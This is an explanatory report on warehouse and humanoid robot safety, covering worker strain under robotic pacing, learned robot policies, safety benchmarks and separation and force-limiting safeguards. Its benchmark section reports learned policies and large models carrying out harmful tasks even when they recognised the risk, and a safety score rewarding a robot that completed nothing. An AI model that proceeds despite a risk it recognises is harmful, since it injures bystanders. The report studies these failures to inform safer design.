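Amazon expected far higher work rates at its robotic sites than at its older ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the strain comes from the robots and how much from the targets. Kowalski's survey of 1,506 hourly workers at 16 fulfilment centres of a US retailer, which Kowalski calls Sigma, provides a useful contrast. Sigma handles similar goods at all its sites, but some use robots, some use conveyors, and at others people pull carts by hand.

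Neither Sigma's productivity standards nor its workers' actual productivity differed significantly between the three kinds of site. Robots therefore don't automatically bring higher productivity standards. Amazon chose to expect more from its pickers, which Sigma apparently did not do with similar machines.

Workers at Sigma's robotic sites still reported less control over their tasks, less variety, less support from colleagues and supervisors, and a stronger wish to leave than cart workers did. Their answers resembled those of conveyor workers. Reported physical demands were about the same as at cart sites, although the robots had taken over the hauling.

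Among people who worked directly with robots, those at goods-to-person stations reported higher physical demands than those who walked with a mobile robot. This supports the idea that standing in one place and reaching is hard on the body even without Amazon's targets. But station workers may have picked faster than colleagues with mobile robots at the same site, which site-wide averages would hide. With only sixteen sites divided between three technologies, moderate differences in productivity could also have gone undetected. Some of the reported physical demand may instead reflect a sense of having little control, which the tile experiment suggests can make a job seem more tiring.

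### Speed, distance and predictability

Laboratory studies of stress mostly use a robot arm at a bench. *Understanding Workers’ Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Arai and colleagues in which people showed more signs of stress when they worked one metre from the robot than when they worked 1.5 or 2 metres away. Arai and colleagues measured an electrical response of the skin that changes when someone is startled or anxious. Two other studies in the review found higher stress when the arm moved at one metre per second, which is slower than an ordinary walk.

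Operators were less stressed when they could change the robot's speed themselves, and less stressed when they controlled it manually than when it ran autonomously. In an experiment by Messeri and colleagues, stress was highest when the robot set its pace solely to get more work out of the person.

A faster arm usually finishes its part of the job sooner, so these studies can confuse fear of the machine with pressure to keep up. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots (2024)* cites an experiment in which people working with a faster arm reported a higher workload and felt they had to finish their own task sooner to keep up. In the tile experiment, timing alone added time pressure, so some of the stress that other studies attribute to fast movement may come from the timing of the work.

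More space or a barrier should help people who are afraid of a robot arm, but not people who feel rushed. Most of the evidence on distance applies to workers who share an aisle with a vehicle or a bench with an arm, not to pickers at Amazon's pod stations, who already stand outside the area where the robots drive.

A skin response isn't an injury, and some wariness is useful near heavy machinery. A worker who feels uneasy one metre from a robot arm may step back. Designers who treat lower stress as proof of greater safety might build a robot so pleasant that people stand closer to it than they should.

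Working with a robot can also affect posture. In *Dynamic Balance Control and Postural Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, 14 men did a standing handling task alone and with a collaborative robot. With the robot, the point under their feet where their weight acted moved further and faster, a sign of poorer balance. The result was similar for both types of robot assistance. Swaying more during a short task is weak evidence about back injuries, but it shows that a robot can change how the whole body works even when the hands do the same job.

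There is less direct evidence on predictability. Koreis and Klumpp suggest that their vehicles saved time because pickers could anticipate their movements and so hesitated less. This explanation is reasonable, but the data include only pick times, not hesitation or what pickers expected. Researchers could test it by running two vehicles at the same average speed, one of which stops and turns at irregular moments, and filming how far people stay from each. The results would matter most for robots whose movements nobody has specified in advance.

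### Watching a robot that usually works

When a machine rarely fails, people have less reason to check it. Cymek and colleagues tested this by asking people to look for defects on circuit boards. Participants who believed that a competent robot had already checked the boards found fewer defects, according to Gizmodo's *Humans Are More Likely to Slack Off When Working With Robots*. Psychologists call putting in less effort when a partner shares the job "social loafing".

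*Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction*, an editorial that discusses the experiment, suggests that less attentive workers could also overlook hazards around them. That is a large inference from a laboratory task. Participants who miss a defect come to no harm, whereas a worker who misses a moving vehicle could lose a foot, so people may watch vehicles more carefully than circuit boards. On the other hand, someone who has passed the same vehicle ten thousand times without incident has far more reason to stop looking than a participant in a short experiment.

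Even a moderate loss of attention could cancel out an improvement in the robot. Suppose a robot fails to detect a person in 1 of every 1,000 close encounters, and the person notices and steps away in 90% of those cases. That leaves one collision per 10,000 encounters. Engineers then halve the robot's failures to 1 in 2,000, and workers come to trust it so much that they notice only half of them:

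(1 ÷ 2,000) × 0.5 = 1 ÷ 4,000

In this invented example, collisions are now two and a half times as common, even though the robot is twice as good. Attention may not fall nearly that far in practice. But testing the robot alone would show only the improvement, so a safety case that also relies on people to get out of the way needs to measure how alert they are after months of working beside the robot.

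Stepping into a robot's path to save time is a different behaviour, because the person may be fully aware of the danger. None of the experiments here tested it, but accident reports suggest that it happens, since many victims had reached into a machine to clear a jam without stopping it properly. To study it in a laboratory, researchers would need to pay participants by the item and offer them a slow, safe route and a quick one across the robot's path. However, participants would know that the researchers could not let the robot hit them. Virtual reality would allow more dangerous situations, but people may take risks with a simulated robot that they wouldn't take with a real one. It would probably be more informative to film real aisles and check whether people cross a robot's path more often when they are behind on their rate.

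### Ten minutes and ten hours

The participants in these experiments were unlike most warehouse workers. Twelve of the 20 people in the tile experiment had a master's degree or higher. The Dutch logistics students were a closer match, but their average age was 18, just over half had never picked orders, and 93% had never worked with such a vehicle. Inexperience probably exaggerates some effects, such as stress near a robot, which may fade as people get used to it. Other effects, such as motor contagion, could grow with practice.

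The short sessions are a bigger problem. Participants spent about 15 minutes with each version of the tile-placing robot, and a little over three minutes in total working at the same time as the humanoid in each condition. A ten-hour shift is far longer, and the injuries in Amazon's logs often develop over weeks or months. People can keep up a punishing pace for ten minutes without ill effects, so sessions this short would miss the damage even if fast work were very harmful. The tile and vehicle experiments recorded ratings, times and errors, but not muscle activity. Their results are consistent with machine pacing making people feel rushed, but do not show whether it injures them.

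Longer experiments would help researchers understand fatigue, but they can't ethically keep people working at a pace they expect to cause lasting injury. They could instead measure how quickly muscles tire over a full shift at a pace warehouses already use, with and without short gaps between tasks. Amazon could study such shifts in its pilots on breaks and job rotation, but the public results are inconclusive.

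Another difference is that participants in these experiments couldn't lose a job, and little happened if they fell behind the robot. Vasalya and colleagues paid each participant about 2,000 yen, and the Dutch students got course credit. Amazon's slowest pickers risked a write-up, so the same robot might push people harder in Amazon's warehouses than in a laboratory. Most experiments also pair one person with one robot, so they leave out the comparison with colleagues that Amazon's ranking depends on.

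Researchers could test that pressure fairly cheaply. They could have people work beside identical robots running at the same rate, pay some a flat fee, and tell the others that the slowest one in twenty will lose a bonus. If the ranked participants worked faster, made more errors or took fewer pauses, the difference would come from the ranking.

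## General-purpose learned robots now working near people

Most of the robots in those experiments made movements that a researcher had programmed. Companies are now bringing robots controlled by learned policies into warehouses and factories, and nobody has programmed these robots' movements. They have worked near people for too few hours to have much of an injury record, so most of the evidence about their safety comes from simulations. In simulation, learned policies almost always go ahead with a task even when it would hurt someone.

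### From demonstrations to movements

Many general-purpose policies start as a vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Developers then collect demonstrations. Typically a person steers the robot through a task by remote control, such as putting a bottle in a bin, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and every movement. The developers feed these recordings to the network and adjust it until its output is close to what the person did next. The result is a function:

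next movements = f(camera images, instruction, joint positions)

The policy usually outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, that lasts a fraction of a second or a little longer. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and computes the next chunk, often several times a second. Researchers call this kind of policy a vision-language-action model.

While the robot carries out a chunk of actions, it relies on images taken before the chunk began. If a chunk lasts half a second and a person reaches in at two metres a second, the hand can travel a metre before the policy receives a new image. Until then, a separate mechanism has to protect the person.

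Training also doesn't teach these models to decline a command they are able to carry out, because they learn by imitating completed tasks, as Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Jump In*. If nobody stood in the way during the demonstrations, the robot's response to a person in its path depends on how the network extrapolates from them.

Some newer policies learn from video first. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a model trained on a large collection of video, images and audio, then adapted to robot control. Models of this kind predict what the cameras will show next as well as how the robot should move. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, contrasts them with the policies that the robotics company Telexistence uses today, which map images directly to motor commands without predicting what will happen. Prediction might help a robot anticipate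 a reaching hand, but a policy that accurately predicts a collision may still not avoid it unless its training penalises collisions.

### Why a planned route is easier to check

Amazon's pod-carrying robots, called drive units, work very differently. They move on a grid of marked floor locations, where, according to *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), they can only move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Central software assigns their trips, and people normally stay outside the area. Amazon is still improving this kind of planning. *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, 2026) treats routing as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving many things from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible.

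An engineer can check a drive unit's route before the robot sets off, but a learned arm sends continuous commands to several joints at once, so there is no list of movements to check. According to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026), the company Generalist promotes its model's ability to improvise new moves when something disrupts a task. Improvising may help the robot recover a dropped box, but it also prevents a person nearby from learning what the robot will do by watching it work normally.

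Learned policies can also fail in scenes that differ from their training data. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark built on 66 simulated scenarios, found that changing the scene layout or the camera images reduced safety far more than rewording the instruction. Warehouses often change in these ways, for example when managers rearrange the floor for peak season or someone knocks a camera out of position.

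Retraining is another difference, because a new version of a policy can behave differently even on tasks that nobody meant to change. Hours of safe work by the old version are therefore weaker evidence about the new one. When Chang and colleagues gave three policies extra training on harmless tasks, the policies got better at similar tasks but also caused more harm in dangerous scenes.

Developers want one model to do many jobs, but training it to fold boxes might affect how it handles totes. If a thousand robots run the same model, they also share its flaws. The advantage is that every robot's working hours count as evidence about the same policy, and a correction can reach the whole fleet. But the operator has to record those hours and keep the version fixed long enough to learn from them.

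### Humanoids

Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled in 2026, but that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms in October. The people nearest to them are therefore mostly engineers and visitors, whose experience is weak evidence about working near one for a ten-hour shift.

The largest warehouse plan is from GXO, a logistics company. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO agreed in November to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, as a service and only if trials succeed. Since 2024, GXO has used Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit to move totes at a warehouse in Georgia, in a work cell that people stay out of. If GXO also keeps Apollo in separate cells, even 1,000 robots would produce little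 evidence about sharing an aisle with people.

The best-known trial in a car plant is at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a Figure AI robot placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. The welding line set the robot's pace, and factories normally fence such lines off. Figure reported that the robot ran for a little over 1,250 hours, about as long as one full-time employee works in eight months.

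### Amazon's stowing arm and the person who feeds it

Amazon's touch-sensing robot, Vulcan, takes over some of the work people do at pod stations. According to Amazon, it handles items in the top rows, about eight feet up, and just above the floor, so that people can work at a comfortable height. It can also signal a person for help with an item it can't move. Fortune (2025) reported that one version was in use in Spokane, Washington, and another was being tested in Hamburg, with more American and German sites planned for 2026.

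*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), Amazon's technical paper, describes what appears to be the Spokane machine in much more detail. Cameras photograph the pod, and learned models estimate how much space each bin has behind its elastic bands. The software then picks an item, a bin and one of a fixed set of movements, such as sweeping the other items aside. Only part of the system is learned, so the robot is less likely to make a surprising movement than one that runs entirely on a learned policy.

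Even so, up to 5% of the time, the system relaxed its safety margins for fitting items or chose a movement at random, to collect training data on attempts it would not otherwise make. The risk was to the goods, and the same practice would be harder to defend in a robot that works within reach of people.

A person still has to feed the robots. The worker takes items out of totes, checks them for damage, sets aside any that the robot can't handle, such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. One worker feeds three robots. In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people stowing by hand on the same floor. If all three robots run at that speed, the feeder has to supply

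3 × 224 = 672 items an hour

or one every 5.4 seconds, nearly three times as many as a person stowing by hand. At the design speed of 300 an hour it would be 900, or one every four seconds. Over nine hours, 672 an hour comes to about 6,000 items, three times the limit that Amazon's ergonomists calculated for pickers. That limit assumed the postures of picking from a pod, and moving items from a tote to a conveyor probably puts less load on the back. But the feeder's hands and wrists have far more to do.

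The feeder stands at a separate station, linked to the robots by conveyor, so a collision is unlikely. The robots largely set the pace, but each has a buffer of 32 items. At 224 items an hour, a full buffer lasts between eight and nine minutes, so the feeder can pause briefly without stopping the robots. A picker has less time to pause when the next pod arrives within seconds, but the feeder has to work faster after a pause to refill the buffers.

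Amazon's Tye Brady told Fortune that the company aims to eliminate "every menial, mundane, and repetitive job out there". But the robots have created a new repetitive job, feeding three robots, which Amazon may also automate.

Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, the people still stowing by hand would work 4.5% faster and no longer need step ladders. Their average would rise from 243 to about 254 items an hour, or almost 100 more in a nine-hour shift. According to The Robot Report, Aaron Parness, who leads the work, argues that keeping people at mid-level shelves could reduce injuries. It would probably prevent some falls and overhead strains, but people would also handle more items an hour, the same trade as when pods replaced walking, on a smaller scale.

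The robots also create work by making mistakes. Of 100,000 attempts, 85.9% succeeded, 9.3% failed without harm and 3.8% knocked an item to the floor. A robot that stows 224 items an hour makes about 261 attempts, so it causes roughly ten drops an hour:

261 × 0.038 ≈ 10

Hudson and colleagues don't give a figure for how often people drop things. If someone has to reach into the cell to collect dropped items, that is a concern, because conventional robots mostly injure people who are clearing up after a fault. Another 0.8% of attempts ended in other problems, such as an item hanging out of its bin, which could fall later while a drive unit carries the pod. The bear repellent accident seems to have begun with such a fall, though the feeder's checks should keep a can like that away from the robot.

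### Proteus and DeepFleet

Amazon is also changing how its mobile robots move. In June 2026 it presented a new version of Proteus. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes the robot as able to respond to conversational prompts. Tech Times' *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push* (2026) reports that it roams freely instead of staying in a closed-off area, and that Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in 2027. Of these machines, Proteus comes closest to a test of robots and people sharing space, but the new version is only just being introduced.

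DeepFleet is a group of learned models that forecast the traffic of Amazon's drive units. It doesn't move any robot's arm or wheels, and the people affected by it mostly stand at stations around the edge of the floor. I include it because it could affect how fast they work.

Amazon Robotics trained four versions of a model that predicts what warehouse robots will do over the next 60 seconds. The training data came from its own warehouses, with about 5 million robot-hours for the most accurate version, and include each robot's position, direction, destination and whether it is carrying something. In a test on seven warehouse floors not in the training data, the best model's predicted paths were off by an average of 8.7 metres, but its estimate of how much time robots lose to congestion was off by only 3.4%. The forecasts are therefore useful for managing traffic but much too coarse for avoiding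 collisions with people.

Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* quotes the company's claim that DeepFleet will cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. The effect on pickers depends on how Amazon uses the time saved. If pods already queue at every station, Amazon can run fewer robots and pickers will notice nothing. If pickers sometimes wait for a pod, they will wait less and lose a few seconds of rest. The variables Amazon Robotics lists do not include workers or their fatigue. A planner that uses these forecasts would therefore treat a gap between pods as a delay unless someone programmed it otherwise, though the same software could just as easily schedule a 10-second gap.

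Automated Warehouse also reports that Amazon's newest warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Those jobs are usually less repetitive, but people also get caught in robots during maintenance. A safety comparison between Shreveport and an older site should count these workers' hours separately.

### The Figure complaint

The most detailed public allegation about the safety of humanoid robots comes from a lawsuit rather than an accident report. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleged that Figure had fired him in September, days after he made his most thorough safety complaints. According to the lawsuit, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch-deep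 gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also accused the company of weakening a safety plan after showing it to investors.

Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his allegations were falsehoods which it would discredit in court.

A complaint gives one side's account, and the writer has an interest in making it alarming. The claim about skull fractures would also be true of an ordinary factory arm, but factories keep people out of the arm's reach, which doesn't work for a robot meant to share a kitchen or an aisle with them. The refrigerator incident is more informative, if the account is accurate, because it would be the kind of near miss that injury records leave out. Nobody was hurt, so the public would not have learned of it without the lawsuit.

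### How small the record is

Official counts of robot accidents don't cover these robots. The four main ones end between 2017 and 2022, before companies began putting the robots to work. Unlike a drive unit, a two-legged robot can fall without any contact or mistake by a person nearby, so there are almost no records of this hazard.

An absence of reported injuries would mean very little at this stage anyway. Hudson and colleagues write that Amazon's stowing robots had completed over 500,000 stows. At 224 an hour, that is about 2,200 hours of work. Even if nobody had been hurt, and someone had been next to a robot the whole time, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate would be

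(3 ÷ 2,200) × 200,000 ≈ 270 per 100 full-time workers a year

Amazon's warehouses had 6.1 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2023, so those hours could not rule out a robot more than 40 times as dangerous as the whole job. The 1,250 hours at BMW give an even higher limit, 480 injuries per 100 workers. A trial this short can show little about how dangerous a robot is, whatever happens in it, so these limits are not estimates of the danger.

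Robot-hours could accumulate quickly. A thousand Apollos working 40 hours a week would reach 100,000 robot-hours in two and a half weeks, although only the hours with people nearby would count. But companies also abandon machines before they have built up a record. In October 2025, Amazon's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms. By late February 2026, Amazon had added a note saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but was keeping the underlying technology.

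### Dangerous scenes in simulation

Simulations avoid this problem, because researchers can put a virtual hand in a robot's way thousands of times. Chang and colleagues built 91 household scenes in which a robot cannot follow its instruction without causing harm, so the only correct response is not to do the task. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. They tested eight learned policies and scored a run as harmful if, for example, the door touched the cat.

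The policies almost never held back. Only one of the eight, OpenVLA, ever stayed still, in 4.4% of runs. Most runs ended without harm because the robot failed at the task. Chang and colleagues then gave three of the policies extra training on scenes with similar objects and no hazards:

| Policy | Failed before extra training | Failed after | Caused harm before | Caused harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
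| π0.5 | 81.0% | 65.4% | 19.0% | 34.6% |
| π0 | 98.0% | 86.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| OpenVLA | 94.5% | 89.0% | 1.1% | 11.0% |

A low harm rate in this test therefore mostly reflects the robots' incompetence, and it should rise as they improve. π0.5 did worst in scenes where the instruction was harmless and only the picture showed the danger, causing harm in half of them after the extra training. These scenes are the most relevant to warehouses, where an instruction to put a tote on a shelf is harmless unless someone is standing in front of the shelf.

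Large general-purpose models did better when they controlled the same robot through simple commands, but not as well as their answers suggested. GPT-6 Astra rated 89% of the instructions as risky when asked, but when it controlled the robot, it refused in 57% of runs and caused harm in 39%. In about half of the harmful runs across all twelve such models, the model's written comments mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard. Adding one sentence to remind the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings cut the harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. So part of the problem is that models don't act on risks they can recognise.

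*HazardArena (2026)* compares safe and dangerous scenes in pairs that need the same movements. It found that training on safe tasks makes policies more capable without making them reliably safe.

*ROBOSHACKLES (2026)* reports that ten families of policies were unsafe 100% of the time in scenes that could injure someone. The test gives a policy one opening image and counts any predicted movement above a small threshold as unsafe, so a robot backing away from a hand would fail. The result confirms that these policies don't freeze when they should, but the test doesn't measure how often they would hurt someone.

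Collisions have been easier to measure. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026), only 40.6% to 57.8% of the learned policies' successful runs were free of collisions, so the success rate alone would hide collisions in about half of those runs. Systems that used a vision-language model to choose the route did better, with 77.8% to 89.5% of successful runs free of collisions, but they were hardly more careful around obstacles that called for more caution. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) makes the same point about robot arms, with examples of policies that completed a task but pressed too hard or pushed something else out of place. Its "bystanders" appear to be nearby objects, not people.

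Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether weak policies are safer. Chang and colleagues found that the least capable policies caused the least harm, while *ForesightSafety-VLA* found that weaker models failed more dangerously. In *ROBOGATE (2026)*, a test with 68 simulated industrial scenarios, seven learned models completed none of the tasks, and one of them, SmolVLA, still had 66 collisions. The results probably differ because the tests count different things. Chang and colleagues look for one particular harm in each scene, so in a scene that tests for harm to a cat, an arm that misses the cat but knocks over a lamp is not marked down, even though that collision would matter to a worker nearby.

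*ROBOGATE* also shows that a safety score can favor a robot that does nothing useful. A version of NVIDIA's GR00T model had eight collisions before extra training and none afterwards, which gave it the best score of the seven models, 49 out of 100. But it still completed no tasks, and its average run fell from 64 seconds to 2. A conventional program completed all 68 scenarios. These models may have improved since, and some had no training for the tasks, but the comparison is a good reason not to replace a working program with a learned policy where the job never changes.

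Some evidence suggests that the policies register danger without acting on it. *Beyond Behaviour (2026)* showed videos of accidents to learned policies and measured how their internal activity changed. As the harm approached, the parts that process images and language responded more strongly, while the parts that generate movement responded less. Much of this was a reaction to movement on the screen, and controlling for that shrank the effect near the accident to about a third of its size. The remaining effect might still be useful for a warning system.

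Few of these tests include a person who moves. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that the unsafe agent in earlier benchmarks is often not a robot beside a human. Its test puts simulated people in a room with a robot and measures whether a vision-language model can recognise or anticipate contact. This is closer to what a warehouse needs, though recognising a collision is not enough to prevent it.

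### The work left to people

None of these benchmarks measures the workload that a robot leaves to the people around it. Nine of the benchmarks listed in *Vision-Language-Action Safety (2026)*, a survey of the field, are simulations that measure things such as task success, resistance to attacks and agreement with safety rules. One also estimates how much money a navigating robot would make. A robot could score perfectly on all nine and still need someone to feed it an item every four seconds.

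This is partly a matter of who builds the tests. Robotics researchers can simulate a collision on a computer, but to measure fatigue they would need people, shifts and an employer's permission. Some of the necessary figures are simple, however. Success rates, which nearly every developer publishes, already imply a workload. Generalist's model reached 99% reliability, according to Ars Technica. Suppose that a robot with that success rate handles 224 items an hour, and a person has to deal with each failure. One person looking after 20 of these robots would face

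0.01 × 224 × 20 ≈ 45 failures an hour

or one every 80 seconds. If the developer then halves the failure rate and the employer assigns 40 robots to each person, the robots are twice as reliable and the person is exactly as busy. A benchmark could report failures that need a person per 1,000 tasks, how long each takes to fix and whether the person has to reach into the robot's space. Amazon already has most of this for its stowing robots, because human observers labelled the outcome of all 100,000 attempts.

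## Safeguards for robots whose behaviour is learned

In simulation, learned policies almost never refrain from tasks that would hurt someone, so manufacturers try to make their robots safe whatever movements the policy generates. Separate safety functions limit the robot's speed, the force it can apply and how close it can come to a person. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a version of this design in the company's humanoid, Digit, which carries a safety controller, a small industrial computer that steps in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

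The safety controller reads the robot's joint positions and the sensors that detect people, compares the readings with fixed limits, and slows or stops the robot if any reading is outside them. These checks don't depend on how the policy produced a movement, so engineers can test the controller with the worst commands they can think of. They can also retrain the policy without repeating every test, as long as the robot's speed, load and stopping distance stay within the tested ranges.

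### Keeping a distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the two can touch. The distance it must keep is a sum, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* sets out:

protective distance = person's travel + robot's travel before it reacts + robot's stopping distance + allowance for reach + allowances for measurement error

The person's travel distance includes all the ground they cover until the robot has stopped. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop.

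| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| Allowances for reach and error | | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to walk. Slowing the robot has the same effect. At half the speed with the same braking, it would need about 0.79 metres.

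Delay is expensive. If the system takes another 0.3 seconds to detect the person, both keep moving during that time, which adds

(1.6 + 1) × 0.3 = 0.78 metres

and brings the total to 1.97 metres. With almost two metres of clearance around every robot, there would be little point in removing the fence from a crowded aisle.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a wider warning field around it. The robot runs at normal speed when the warning field is clear, slows linearly as a person crosses it, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the fields end at 1.2 and 2.2 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.7 metres away.

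The reach allowance exists because an arm or leg can enter the field before the scanner detects it. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives the usual rule for laser systems as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor can detect. If that size is 50 millimetres, the allowance is 288 millimetres, nearly all of the 0.3 metres in the example.

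The required distance between robot and person also depends on how fast the designer expects people to move. If the system can't measure a person's speed, ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, assumes 1.6 metres a second at distances above half a metre and 2 metres a second closer in. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a slow robot and, because its workspace is small, a person moving at 0.8 metres a second. Its figures give a distance of about 0.35 metres, which it calls conservative. At 1.6 metres a second the same robot would need about 0.53 metres. A short distance on a data sheet may therefore reflect an assumption that people move slowly, which is a poor assumption in a warehouse that ranks its workers by speed.

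### Detecting people with a neural network

A laser scanner detects objects without distinguishing a person from a cardboard box. Bricher and Müller tested four kinds of neural network that find people, or individual body parts, in images from a depth camera. A robot using them could work at full speed when nobody was close, and slow to a speed at which contact would be tolerable when someone was. When the robot tightened screws on an engine block, the best network cut its cycle time by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner.

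However, the networks had a delay of up to nearly 0.9 seconds, which at walking speed added almost 1.4 metres to the separation distance. When the person was six metres from the camera, the networks could misplace some body parts by more than half a metre, and in certain poses one of them didn't detect the person at all. The experiment involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller call their work a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

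The network's result also had to pass through a safety controller, because the robot changes its speed limit only in response to signals from certified equipment. The controller protects the signal on its way to the robot, but it can't correct the result if the network has overlooked someone.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, try to reduce needless stops in a different way. Standard monitoring assumes that a person keeps walking at a constant speed, so the robot often halts for someone who is already slowing down. Parma, Tonola and colleagues use the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance that would remain if the robot braked now. A mathematical filter called a control barrier function then adjusts the robot's movement just enough to keep that distance safe. This kind of filter can sit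 between a learned policy and the motors. One of their two versions strayed 63% less from the planned path than the other, which matters because people nearby find it harder to predict a robot that swerves to avoid them than one that slows down.

### Limiting the force of contact

A robot that works at the same bench as a person can't keep a metre away. Under power and force limiting, it may touch someone, but only gently enough not to injure them. An older version of the main industrial robot standard set one limit for the whole body, 150 newtons of static force or 80 watts of power, according to *Role of Reference Frames for a Safe Human–Robot Interaction* (Borboni, Pagani and colleagues, 2023). ISO/TS 15066 replaced that limit with separate limits for each part of the body.

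To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the quantities involved: the maximum force F, the stiffness k of the body part, and the effective masses of the robot and the body part. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F² ÷ 2k, and setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

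maximum speed = F ÷ √(μ × k)

where μ is the product of the two masses divided by their sum.

Suppose a person's chest can take 150 newtons, has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and has an effective mass of 40 kilograms (round numbers for illustration). A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms could move at up to 0.34 metres a second without exceeding that force in a collision. If the arm picks up a 23-kilogram box, about the 50 pounds that Agility's newest robot can lift, the limit falls to 0.22 metres a second. The safety controller therefore needs data on what the robot is carrying, or it must be set for the heaviest load and run the robot slowly all the time.

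The body-part limits in ISO/TS 15066 draw on a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it hurt. Pain starts well before injury, so the limits leave a margin. But slow pressure on a volunteer differs from an unexpected collision, and the volunteers may not represent an older worker with a sore shoulder.

*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes collision tests in which the German Aerospace Center had a lightweight robot push screwdrivers, knives and needles into lamb tissue and artificial skin. Some tests used a human arm under controlled conditions. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into the tissue. When the robot detected force and stopped automatically, the researchers saw no injuries. They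 still concluded that robots working with people should use tools without sharp edges. This is sensible, since a blade does damage at forces that a blunt gripper could apply harmlessly.

Bricher and Müller also measured their own robot's collisions, ten times at each of five speeds. Force determined the speed limit when the robot moved towards a person, but pressure also affected the limit when it moved downwards and could squeeze a hand against the workpiece.

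The same robot arm can be safe in one job and dangerous in another. At a chess tournament in Moscow, a robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. According to Hamrikova and colleagues, the manufacturer said the robot had a force-limiting mode and should have stopped on contact. But the people who set it up had given it a rigid gripper and no sensor to detect a person, and they had not planned for a child moving unpredictably.

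### When stopping is dangerous

Most safety functions work by stopping the robot, which is nearly always safe for an arm bolted to the floor. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Agility learned this from an early version of Digit, whose safety controller was a separate unit outside the robot. If communication between the two failed, the robot fell over.

Agility then moved the controller on board its Digit robot and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) explains that this stop keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power. Even so, Agility kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

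Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, should be able to work without them. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, it looks out for people and then moves away, stops or sits down. Sitting removes most of the danger of a fall, but if it took 1.5 seconds, a person could walk 2.4 metres before the robot was stable. The separation distance should also allow for the robot's height, since a robot 1.7 metres tall can fall on someone 1.7 metres away without taking a step. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story, notes that legged robots are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

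A robot's load causes similar trouble. A large box in its arms extends its reach and may block its cameras. If the robot lets go when it stops, the box could land on someone's feet.

Some hazards have little to do with distance or force. A robot can put a can of bear repellent on the edge of a high shelf, or park in front of a fire exit, without exceeding any limit on either. The danger depends on what the object is and what might happen next. A fixed rule, such as a list of items the robot must not handle, can cover a few known cases, but detecting new ones requires a system that can interpret the scene. In practice, that system is another learned model, with the same kind of weaknesses as the policy.

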